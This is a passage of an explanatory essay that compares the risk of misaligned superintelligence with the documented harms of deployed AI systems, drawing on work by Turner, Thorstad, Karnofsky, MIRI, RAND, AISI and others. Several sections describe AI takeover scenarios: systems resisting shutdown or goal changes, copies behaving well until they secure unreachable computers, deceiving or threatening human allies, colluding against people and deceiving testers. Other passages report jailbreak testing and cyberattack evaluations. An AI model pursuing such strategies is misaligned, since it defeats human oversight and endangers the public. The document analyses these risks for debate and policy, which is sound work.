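Here *R* is one possible assignment of rewards, and *V*\* is the greatest total reward, discounted by γ, that the agent can collect from *s* onward. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state because power concerns the future. 𝔼 then averages the result over the possible assignments, and the fraction at the front rescales that average to match a single reward.

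A shut-down agent receives the shutdown reward forever. That reward is 2 on average, so the agent's power is 2. An agent in the room can settle in whichever of A and B has the higher reward. The higher of the two rewards is 8/3 on average, or about 2.7, so the agent has more power in the room than when it is shut down.

Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else. Thorstad replies that an agent can avoid shutdown without trying to take over the world. "Power" in the formula is only the ability to achieve goals of any kind, and an agent devoted to saving whales would want it too. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

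Thorstad also objects that a designer can easily reverse the result. The designer could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the room has two, assigning ten different rewards at random puts the highest one in Dreamland 80% of the time. By Turner's reasoning, most agents would then go to Dreamland, so developers would have an easy way to make agents safe. If a sensible agent would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states was a poor way to predict its behaviour.

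Thorstad also objects that training does not distribute values at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone could have the opposite preference, but it was not mere luck that he turned out otherwise. Likewise, a superintelligence with a reasonable capacity for moral learning and decent training data would not acquire its values at random.

These objections show that the theorem does not prove catastrophe. Defenders can instead argue, without counting anything, that for almost any goal in the outside world, a system achieves more while it is running. Dreamland does not affect this claim, but the claim supports only Goal Realization. Defenders would still have to show that the system had no other values strong enough to restrain it, which depends on what training produces. The aims that training produces are not random, because it rewards particular outward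 behaviour, but very different aims can lead to the same behaviour, so developers may not get the ones they wanted.

Defenders can also say that Thorstad demands too much, because Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about a wide range of agents. Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad quotes, requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways. A single system would be enough if nobody could stop it. This makes the premise about aims easier to defend, but it makes the premise about winning harder to defend, because the dangerous system might have to defeat other AI systems that were working for people. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Someone could agree with him and still give Catastrophic Goal Pursuit a probability of several per cent.

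### Whether it would win

MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* attributes humanity's dominance to its skill at reasoning, planning and doing science. A system that was much better at all three might dominate people in turn. As a lower bound, *The Problem* imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times faster than people do. They would do about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, just as a car 100 times faster would not let anyone shop 100 times faster. But it expects the scientists to plan carefully and to work with tiny machines or microbes, which allow quicker experiments.

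Bostrom also imagines a system with extraordinary abilities, including hacking, persuasion and weapons design. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, makes the argument without them. It describes an AI that can do only what a person working remotely could do. Training the AI takes far more compute than running it, so the developer could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers until there were billions of them.

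The number of copies is uncertain. Karnofsky took his costs from a report that tried to forecast when such a system would arrive. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a range from thousands to hundreds of millions. A few thousand AI workers of human ability would not be able to overpower humanity.

Karnofsky doubts that people could stop an attack by switching off the servers. He expects the copies to behave well until they have secured some computers that people cannot reach, perhaps by paying, deceiving or threatening human allies. Would-be revolutionaries similarly wait when an attack is bound to fail. He also argues that having systems from rival companies would not protect people if those systems cooperated against them. His essay assumes that they would cooperate, because it asks only whether an attack could succeed. The reason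 they would attack has to come from the earlier premises.

Stuart Russell, an author of a leading AI textbook, compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people. But the two sides in chess start with equal forces, and a program that began without its queen and rooks would lose to a good player. Humanity would begin with the armies, factories and power stations. MIRI answers that people will hand over much of this advantage, because an AI system needs access to the world to be useful. The danger therefore depends partly on how much companies and governments come to rely on AI.

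Some of the tasks that a takeover requires may also be too difficult for a system, however intelligent it is. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What if superintelligence is just weak?* thought this might be true of biological attacks, but not of persuading people or of a system copying itself to outside computers.

These arguments require only that the system be decisively stronger than its opponents, not that it have unlimited compute, and Karnofsky's copies need not be superintelligent at all. With literally unlimited compute, an ideal agent such as AIXI would always find the best plan its evidence allowed, so nobody could hope that it would overlook something. But *Davidmanheim's Shortform* suggests that superintelligence might be bounded in some domains, such as chess, where people can mostly follow a superhuman program's moves. Since nobody can build a machine with unlimited compute,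 the literal scenario fails at the first premise and adds nothing to the expected loss, whatever its theoretical value.

### The RAND study of extinction

In 2025 a team at RAND examined whether an AI could physically kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed with one of three methods:

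| Method | Finding | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Very unlikely to cause extinction | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or irradiate all the farmland, and would raise less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs |
| Engineered diseases | Plausible | A combination of pathogens could be almost 100% lethal, but the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves |
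| Heating the atmosphere | Possible, but not with carbon dioxide alone | A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable, if the AI could evade international monitoring |

Human extinction would be hard to cause. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it had that objective, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions, and kept going after society collapsed. They thought it plausible that somebody could create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally.

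The study therefore gives good reason to set aside nuclear war and ordinary global warming as ways AI could cause extinction. It did not confirm the team's hypothesis, since two methods remained possible. It also could not establish how likely either one was, or rule out weapons that nobody has invented yet.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that a superintelligence need not limit itself to the three methods. This is true, but a commenter pointed out that a concrete example of another method would have made the reply stronger.

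The group's better objection is that an AI could take control without killing many people. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of them, or about 0.01%. The analogy is imperfect, because a German army had already invaded and the bombing was only part of the threat. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it needed to cause extinction. Permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, but RAND deliberately studied only extinction.

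### Whether the loss would be permanent

Extinction is permanent, and a loss of control might be too. MIRI argues that a system pursuing one goal would resist being given another, because the change would make it less likely to achieve the first. Cold Takes describes the expected result as a world run entirely according to whatever goals the AI systems happened to have.

A superintelligence that took power could be harder to remove than a human ruler, because a digital system does not age and can make copies of itself. Conquerors and dictators do eventually fall, which is some reason to doubt that its control would be permanent, but they grow old, quarrel over the succession and depend on subjects who may stop obeying.

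An AI that took control might still depend on people for a long time. As long as it needed human workers to repair power stations or manufacture chips, those workers would have a chance to regain control. RAND's condition for extinction, that the AI must be able to keep operating without people, therefore also applies to a lasting takeover.

### Reasons for putting it first

Someone could accept all five premises and still think other problems should come first, perhaps because superintelligence seems far away or because enough people are already working on it. Advocates have several further reasons for giving it priority.

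The most distinctive argument is that there may be no second try. Developers usually improve AI systems by correcting mistakes after the systems fail, which does not work if the first serious failure kills everyone. Having only one try does not guarantee failure. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars succeeded in 1976, after years of tests on Earth. But tests help only if they resemble the real conditions, and tests on a system too weak to take over do not reproduce the situation of one that can.

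MIRI says that giving a person power in a board game, when they know they are being watched, cannot show whether they would abuse real power. This is a strong argument about an AI system that is deceiving its testers. If developers could reliably establish that a system was not deceiving them, they could learn much more from its behaviour in tests.

Safety work may also take a long time. MIRI thinks aligning a superintelligence could easily require several generations of researchers. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on the problem and said that its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". It disbanded the team ten months later. If the work takes 40 years and the technology arrives in 20, people who wait for clear evidence of danger will start much too late.

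But early work may be wasted. Karnofsky himself warns that people can easily prepare for challenges that never come, or come in a very different form. He thinks the effort is worthwhile only for the largest dangers. MIRI sees the long lead time as a reason to stop building more capable systems, since research alone would not finish in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI report, calls for governments to develop the ability to halt dangerous AI activities. MIRI adds that this "off switch" would also be useful in smaller emergencies. Vermeer opposes a shutdown because people would lose benefits they care about to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

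Another reason to rank superintelligence first is the number of people affected. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives. The expected loss is far larger if future generations count, because extinction would also prevent all later lives.

RAND's distinction matters much more to someone who counts future generations. A disaster that kills 99.99% of people alive today is almost as bad for them as one that kills everyone, but it leaves 800,000 survivors, from whom humanity could recover. *Longtermists*, who hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, therefore give special weight to extinction. Some philosophers reply that people who never come to exist have lost nothing. These philosophers can still rank superintelligence first for the sake of the living, but their case then depends more heavily on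 how likely the disaster is.

Finally, advocates say that the problem receives too little attention for its size. The charity 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than work on climate change. One more person usually achieves more in a small field than in a crowded one. The estimate includes work on the danger that a group of people will use AI to seize power, as well as work on misaligned superintelligence.

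Neglect is a reason to join a field only if extra effort can help. 80,000 Hours believes it can. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme of alignment research would find a safe solution, because too few experts can tell a good proposal from a fatal one. If MIRI is right, the extra people would do more good working to halt development.

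## The case for giving more weight to deployed systems

People who give more weight to deployed systems start with harm that has already happened, such as a chatbot praising Hitler or a tax office wrongly demanding money. Showing that these things happened doesn't require predicting what a future machine would want. It is harder to say how much harm there is and how much of it would have happened without AI, and the answers differ by kind of harm.

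### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 cases in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That was 55% more than the 233 cases in 2024, which Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) had called a record. The annual figure stayed below 100 until 2022.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor that automatically collects incidents from news stories in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly figure, and averaged 326 a month over six months, about eleven times the database's rate.

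Human editors check every case in the database, so its records are more reliable, but the records lean towards English-language news and prominent cases. The OECD's monitor covers more countries but depends on what journalists report. Neither counts victims, so an entry may describe one person's loss or an episode like the one in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and produced antisemitic abuse after an update relaxed its filters.

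The totals may be rising because AI is doing more harm, because far more people use it, or because journalists have started looking for such stories. Even if the total harm is growing, each use of AI could be getting safer.

### Fraud and fake images

In March 2025 the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke out about fraudsters who used AI-generated videos to impersonate him. They convinced fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him, and some of the women sent money. One nearly divorced her husband. Criminals impersonated celebrities long before AI existed, but AI makes the impersonation more convincing and cheaper to produce.

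AI's role in other frauds is less clear. After the American retailer Joann Fabrics filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, criminals copied its website, advertised huge discounts and stole shoppers' card details. Security experts told reporters that AI tools can now clone a shop's site in minutes. This explains why such frauds are spreading, but it does not show how each site was made or how much of the stolen money AI accounts for.

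With sexual deepfakes, the AI-generated image is itself the harm, so the cause is clear. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. These figures cover only what its analysts found, so the true numbers are probably higher.

### Chatbots and people in distress

The largest figures concern mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the groups overlap. With over 800 million weekly users, these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one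 million users in mental distress*.

These numbers measure distress among users, not harm done by the chatbot. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. The estimates are also uncertain because the conversations are rare. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million concern suicide. A detector that catches them all but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will raise 999 false alarms, so about half its warnings will be wrong.

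The evidence that chatbots cause harm comes mainly from individual cases. One family alleges that ChatGPT guided their teenage son towards suicide. Experts cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* warn that chatbots can encourage dependence and reinforce harmful thinking, particularly in people with a history of mental illness. Stanford HAI also describes a study of over 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of Replika, a companion app. The study found chatbots taking part in verbal abuse, harassment and self-harm. But users chose which excerpts to post in an online community, so the excerpts cannot be used to estimate how common such exchanges are.

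Together, these sources indicate that chatbots have probably contributed to some deaths, but nobody has shown whether chatbots raise or lower the overall number of suicides.

### A wrongful accusation of fraud

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit. The model had learned from earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new one a risk score between 0 and 1. For some years one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, but nobody told them why a score was high.

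A parent who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, could then lose the benefit for the whole year and have to repay what they had already received. Families owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority labelled many of them fraudsters and refused them a normal repayment plan, and some lost their homes.

In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published a report called *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the next month. The state promised at least €30,000 to each of the tens of thousands of affected parents. In 2021 the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, including in the scoring model.

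The model was only part of the cause. Its scores helped determine which families officials would examine, partly on discriminatory grounds. But the law turned a missing signature into a ruinous debt, and fraud teams pursued some groups of parents without using the model. A fairer model would have distributed the suffering differently but not ended it. Causes are often mixed in this way when an automated score feeds into a human decision, which makes "harm caused by AI" hard to add up even when the victims are known.

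### Young workers

The best-known evidence on jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It uses payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare jobs that AI could affect greatly, such as programming and customer service, with jobs it could barely affect. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones after late 2022, controlling for changes that affected everyone at the same firm. Employment of older workers in the exposed jobs held steady or grew.

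That is what we would expect if AI were replacing the simpler tasks that firms give to beginners. But the economists could not assign AI to firms at random, and other things changed in the same period. Interest rates rose, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A 2025 Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of the eleven occupations it covered. AI may plausibly have contributed to the American decline, but this is disputed.

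Neither incident count would include a graduate no firm hired, so the record of harm has gaps even for systems that millions of people use every day.

### Why certain harm might count for more

Harm that has already happened has a probability of 1, even when its size is uncertain, so the harm deployed systems have caused belongs in any calculation of expected loss. But no recorded harm from these systems comes close to the 80 million expected deaths from a 1% chance of extinction. Ranking deployed systems first therefore requires either rejecting the 1% estimate as badly grounded or giving a reason other than expected deaths.

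In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of AI agents misbehave in a laboratory, and often succeeded. The paper ends with an ethics statement that sets out "an alternative ethical perspective", in which priorities should depend on how likely a harm is now, what incentives drive it and how hard it will be to reverse, as well as on how bad the worst case would be.

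According to the statement, the most urgent harms come from powerful governments and companies deliberately using AI for surveillance, war, control of information and automation of work. In these cases the system does what its owner wants, so solving misalignment would not help. It might make matters worse, because a surveillance system that follows orders reliably is more dangerous to the people it watches.

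The point about reversal is also a reason to act soon. Once a government has built its police work around a surveillance system, or a few firms own most of the necessary computers, later reformers face opponents whom the technology has strengthened. But the statement includes no probabilities, so it shows only that severity should not decide the matter alone, which few people who rank superintelligence first would deny.

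### Harm that people can correct

Developers of deployed systems can try a remedy, measure the result and try again. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced 120 days of work on ChatGPT's safeguards for teenagers and people in crisis (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Eight weeks later OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the share of unsatisfactory replies in mental-health conversations by 65% to 80%.

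The company also tested the new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Automated graders rated 91% of its replies acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and had an interest in the outcome. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The tests also measured the replies, not whether fewer people came to harm. Even if ChatGPT replied badly to only one in a hundred of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, that would be 12,000 people.

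Outside testers have also measured progress. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for "universal jailbreaks", which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose about fortyfold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

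Stanford HAI cites experiments in which training a model to improve on one measure, such as privacy, consistently made it worse on others, such as fairness. Correctable harms may also continue for years. The Dutch authority used its scoring model until 2020, although the officials who ran it could have dropped nationality from the inputs at any time.

No one can yet test a safeguard on a superintelligence. Advocates of giving more weight to deployed systems conclude that money spent on reducing the risks of those systems is more likely to do some good. MIRI draws the opposite conclusion, because there may be no second chance if a safeguard fails on a superintelligence. The two sides disagree partly about whether research can achieve anything before there is a superintelligence to test it on.

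### Who bears the risk

It seems unfair that people should suffer from a technology they never chose, but this applies to both kinds of risk, so it alone is not a reason to give deployed systems more weight. The Dutch parents did not ask for a model to score them, and Jin Dong's fans did not agree to the release of software that could imitate his face. A dangerous superintelligence would threaten everyone on Earth, and almost none of them would have agreed to it either.

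Deployed AI systems often benefit one group and harm another. When a tax office uses one, for example, the office may save staff time while a family loses its home. The people best placed to fix the problem may then feel little pressure to do so. The people who build a superintelligence, by contrast, have a personal reason to be careful, because they would die with everyone else if it killed humanity. This difference is a reason for regulators to pay extra attention to deployed systems.

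The people harmed are also often poorly protected to begin with. A family that depends on benefits can seldom afford a lawyer. AI systems tend to work best for people who are already well served. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect. Harm to people who are less well served may also be missing from the evidence, because the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language news.

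Under many ethical theories, a loss matters more when it falls on someone already badly off. Someone who accepts this can give present harms more weight than their numbers alone would justify. But counting each of these losses double, or even ten times over, would not close a gap of tens of millions of lives.

### What institutions can do now

The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that because policymakers and researchers have limited resources, they should spend "the bulk of their time and energy" on more urgent risks than extinction. It accepts that a superintelligence with badly specified goals would be extremely dangerous and that protection against it will eventually be necessary. It also predicts that work on the misalignment of existing systems will offer clues for later.

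In July 2025 the commentary claimed that progress had slowed, that industry was not close to a threatening system and that there was "plenty of time". Results since then from the AI Security Institute (AISI) are evidence against this part of the argument. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the computer-security tasks that AI could complete was doubling every eight months, which means growing nearly threefold in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year, and that the next two models exceeded even that trend.

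That trend concerns one kind of skill and does not show that superintelligence is near, but it makes it unwise to assume there is plenty of time. The argument about resources does not depend on that assumption. A regulator with twenty staff might still put most of them on lending and hiring software, because it has legal powers there and can check whether its orders work.

Institutions can start with existing law. Courts can hold the maker of a defective product liable, and Shapira and colleagues note proposals to apply the same rule to AI agents, or to make companies give up profits they earned unjustly at other people's expense. Companies are also acting. In a survey for Stanford HAI, the share of businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in a year. When asked what held them back, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and 48% named budgets. More training and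 money could help with both.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people kept control of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it and the spread of those products through society. Laboratories can make sudden advances in methods, but organisations change slowly. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, often for good reason. A widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds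 of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people dominate the planet because of their tools and institutions, not just their brains, and that AI is one more tool. In their view, a capable system becomes dangerous only if somebody gives it control over important things, and people can refuse to do so, limit its permissions, monitor it and keep a way to switch it off. They therefore regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of a free press matter far more than catastrophic misalignment.

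They therefore favour *resilience*, making society better at absorbing many kinds of failure, over *nonproliferation*, keeping powerful AI in a few hands. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so filters that protect the recipient work better than restrictions on the model. They add that nonproliferation would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed.

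The essay explains well why impressive test results have often had modest effects on the economy. It is less convincing when it assumes that slow adoption will keep dangerous systems away from power. Chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people within a few years, although many use them lightly. More seriously, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during testing, so it did not depend on organisations adopting anything. Slow adoption offers less protection against a system that can take control of computers nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for systems that stay within the access people allow them, and the other side disputes that a superintelligence would do so.

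### Whose interests the warnings serve

The *Nature* editors suspect that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms, and it can do so in three ways. A company that calls its future product a threat to humanity is also telling investors that the product will be extremely powerful. Rules about a machine that does not exist cost the company nothing today, while liability for a wrongful lending decision would cost it money at once. If governments respond by licensing a few trusted developers, established firms gain protection from new competitors.

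Even people in the industry make such accusations. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained about "fear-based marketing". He was criticising the release of some models only to selected customers, not warnings about superintelligence, and he had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

If a company's motives would lead it to warn of a danger whether or not the danger was real, its warning is not evidence of the danger, though the warning may still be true. This is a fair reason to discount what executives say about extinction and look at the arguments instead. It applies less to someone like Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic to give his warning.

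Those who offer reassurance can have conflicts of interest too. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, so its head has an interest in calling predictions of an apocalypse nonsense. Brookings discloses that Meta is one of its donors and states that no donation influenced the commentary. Discounting claims from interested parties on both sides leaves much the same disagreement.

### Mass harm without superintelligence

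The harms described so far fall on individuals or groups. Some advocates add that existing systems, or slightly better ones, could help cause a disaster on a much larger scale. If they are right, worrying about catastrophe doesn't require believing in superintelligence or assuming "unbounded compute" in either the literal or the loose sense. Most of the evidence comes from testing AI systems on computer hacking and laboratory biology.

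The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking skills on simulated company networks. In April 2026, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Help Net Security covered later results in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (May 2026) and results on a much harder network, Zero Energy, in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026).

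| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
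| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy took five months to build. Unlike The Last Ones, it had strong security and no weakness planted by AISI. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. An attacker would need far less computing power than people imagine for a superintelligence.

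The test conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so these were existing systems but not in the form that companies deploy. No human defenders were watching the network, some standard protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and Haigh noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

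Real attacks are harder to assess. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. Engadget links an AI-powered hack to several days of disruption to the British benefits department's online services. Neither report establishes how much AI contributed, and none of these attacks was a catastrophe.

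The biology evidence is less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory skills that could be misused. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with some of the chatbots' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five laboratory tasks, including the core steps in producing a virus. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

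Only 4 of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that chatbots hindered people. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any chatbot.

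So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real effect. If chatbots had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial like this would have detected it only about a third of the time. The trial also tested beginners, not trained scientists, and used models that companies have since replaced. Its results still suggest that good scores on biology questions do not turn quickly into practical skill. In its December 2025 summary of AISI's work, the British government stated more confidently that AI was already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been out of their reach.

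The hacking results support the claim about mass harm better than the biology results do. But even a complete break-in to one company is far from a disaster that affects millions. To cause such a disaster, somebody would have to repeat the attack against many organisations, or against one that runs something vital such as a power grid, before defenders could respond. This is plausible enough to prepare for, and preparing for it does not require solving the alignment of a superintelligence. Haigh's advice, which he acknowledged was not new, was to fix weaknesses within hours, keep tested backups and take old systems offline.

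### Harms that leave no record

One objection to giving deployed systems more weight is that people who concentrate on measurable harm may neglect a larger danger that can't be measured until it is too late. Officials like problems with statistics because they can show that the numbers improved. They may never fund work to prevent an unprecedented disaster, because there are no statistics on it.

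The space shuttle flew twenty-four times without the loss of a crew before *Challenger* exploded on the next flight. If the risk on each flight was 1 in 100, as NASA's engineers thought, the chance of twenty-four safe flights was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. The clean record therefore gave managers almost no reason to prefer their far lower estimate. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, but this is similarly weak evidence that the risk is small.

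Advocates of giving more weight to deployed systems can answer that *Challenger* did leave a record. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights, but managers did not act on it, and a damaged seal destroyed the shuttle. Investigators who study the failures of deployed systems carefully are more likely to notice warning signs like the damaged seals, and regulators who have practised on small problems will be better prepared for a big one. Researchers can also test by experiment whether attention to one danger takes attention from the other.

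The objection that harms are neglected when they are hard to count applies to some present harms as well as to superintelligence. A graduate who never gets a first job, or a newspaper that slowly loses its readers, leaves little trace in an incident database, but such losses may build up into something much worse.

This reply works better for dangers that give some warning than for the case that worries MIRI most, a system that behaves well under observation because it is deceiving its testers. Such a system would leave no warning signs. Work on deployed systems would help there only if it produced ways to detect deception, and a policy of paying only for reductions in recorded harm would give funders no reason to support that research.

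## The case against ranking one above the other

Some people decline to rank the two risks because they think the harms of deployed systems could add up to an existential catastrophe. Others think both risks come from the same source, the power that AI gives to whoever controls it. If either group is right, some work should reduce both risks.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In a 2023 interview with CNN, Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns about AI "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, because hers were not "existentially serious". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) rejects this division. Most writing on existential risk concerns *decisive* risk, in which the catastrophe is one sudden event, usually caused by a superintelligence. She adds *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms weaken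 society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. This would not require a superintelligence, or "unbounded compute" in either sense.

Kasirzadeh sets her example in 2040, after several harms have been growing for years. Personalised propaganda and faked videos have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves and lose trust in officials. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. AI systems also single out some groups for unfair scrutiny that nobody has to justify.

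Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Essential services stop, financial markets crash and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people cannot agree on what is happening, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

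No single harm in this story would end civilisation. The cyberattack does so much damage because, by the time it happens, markets are unstable, people distrust the authorities and the world has split into rival blocs.

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, so it is not obvious why this collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and that COVID-19 quickly disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why survivors could never rebuild. The world recovered from COVID-19, and Vermeer's estimate that a few thousand people could revive the species applies here too. Kasirzadeh's scenario better supports a weaker claim that she allows for, that accumulated harms could cause a catastrophe short of an existential one.

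### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could be disempowered without any collapse. It argues that economies, states and cultures have broadly served people because they needed human labour and judgement, and that this need will weaken as AI replaces both.

In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Businesses therefore need people to do the work and to buy the results. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose to competitors whose AI systems decide faster and cost less.

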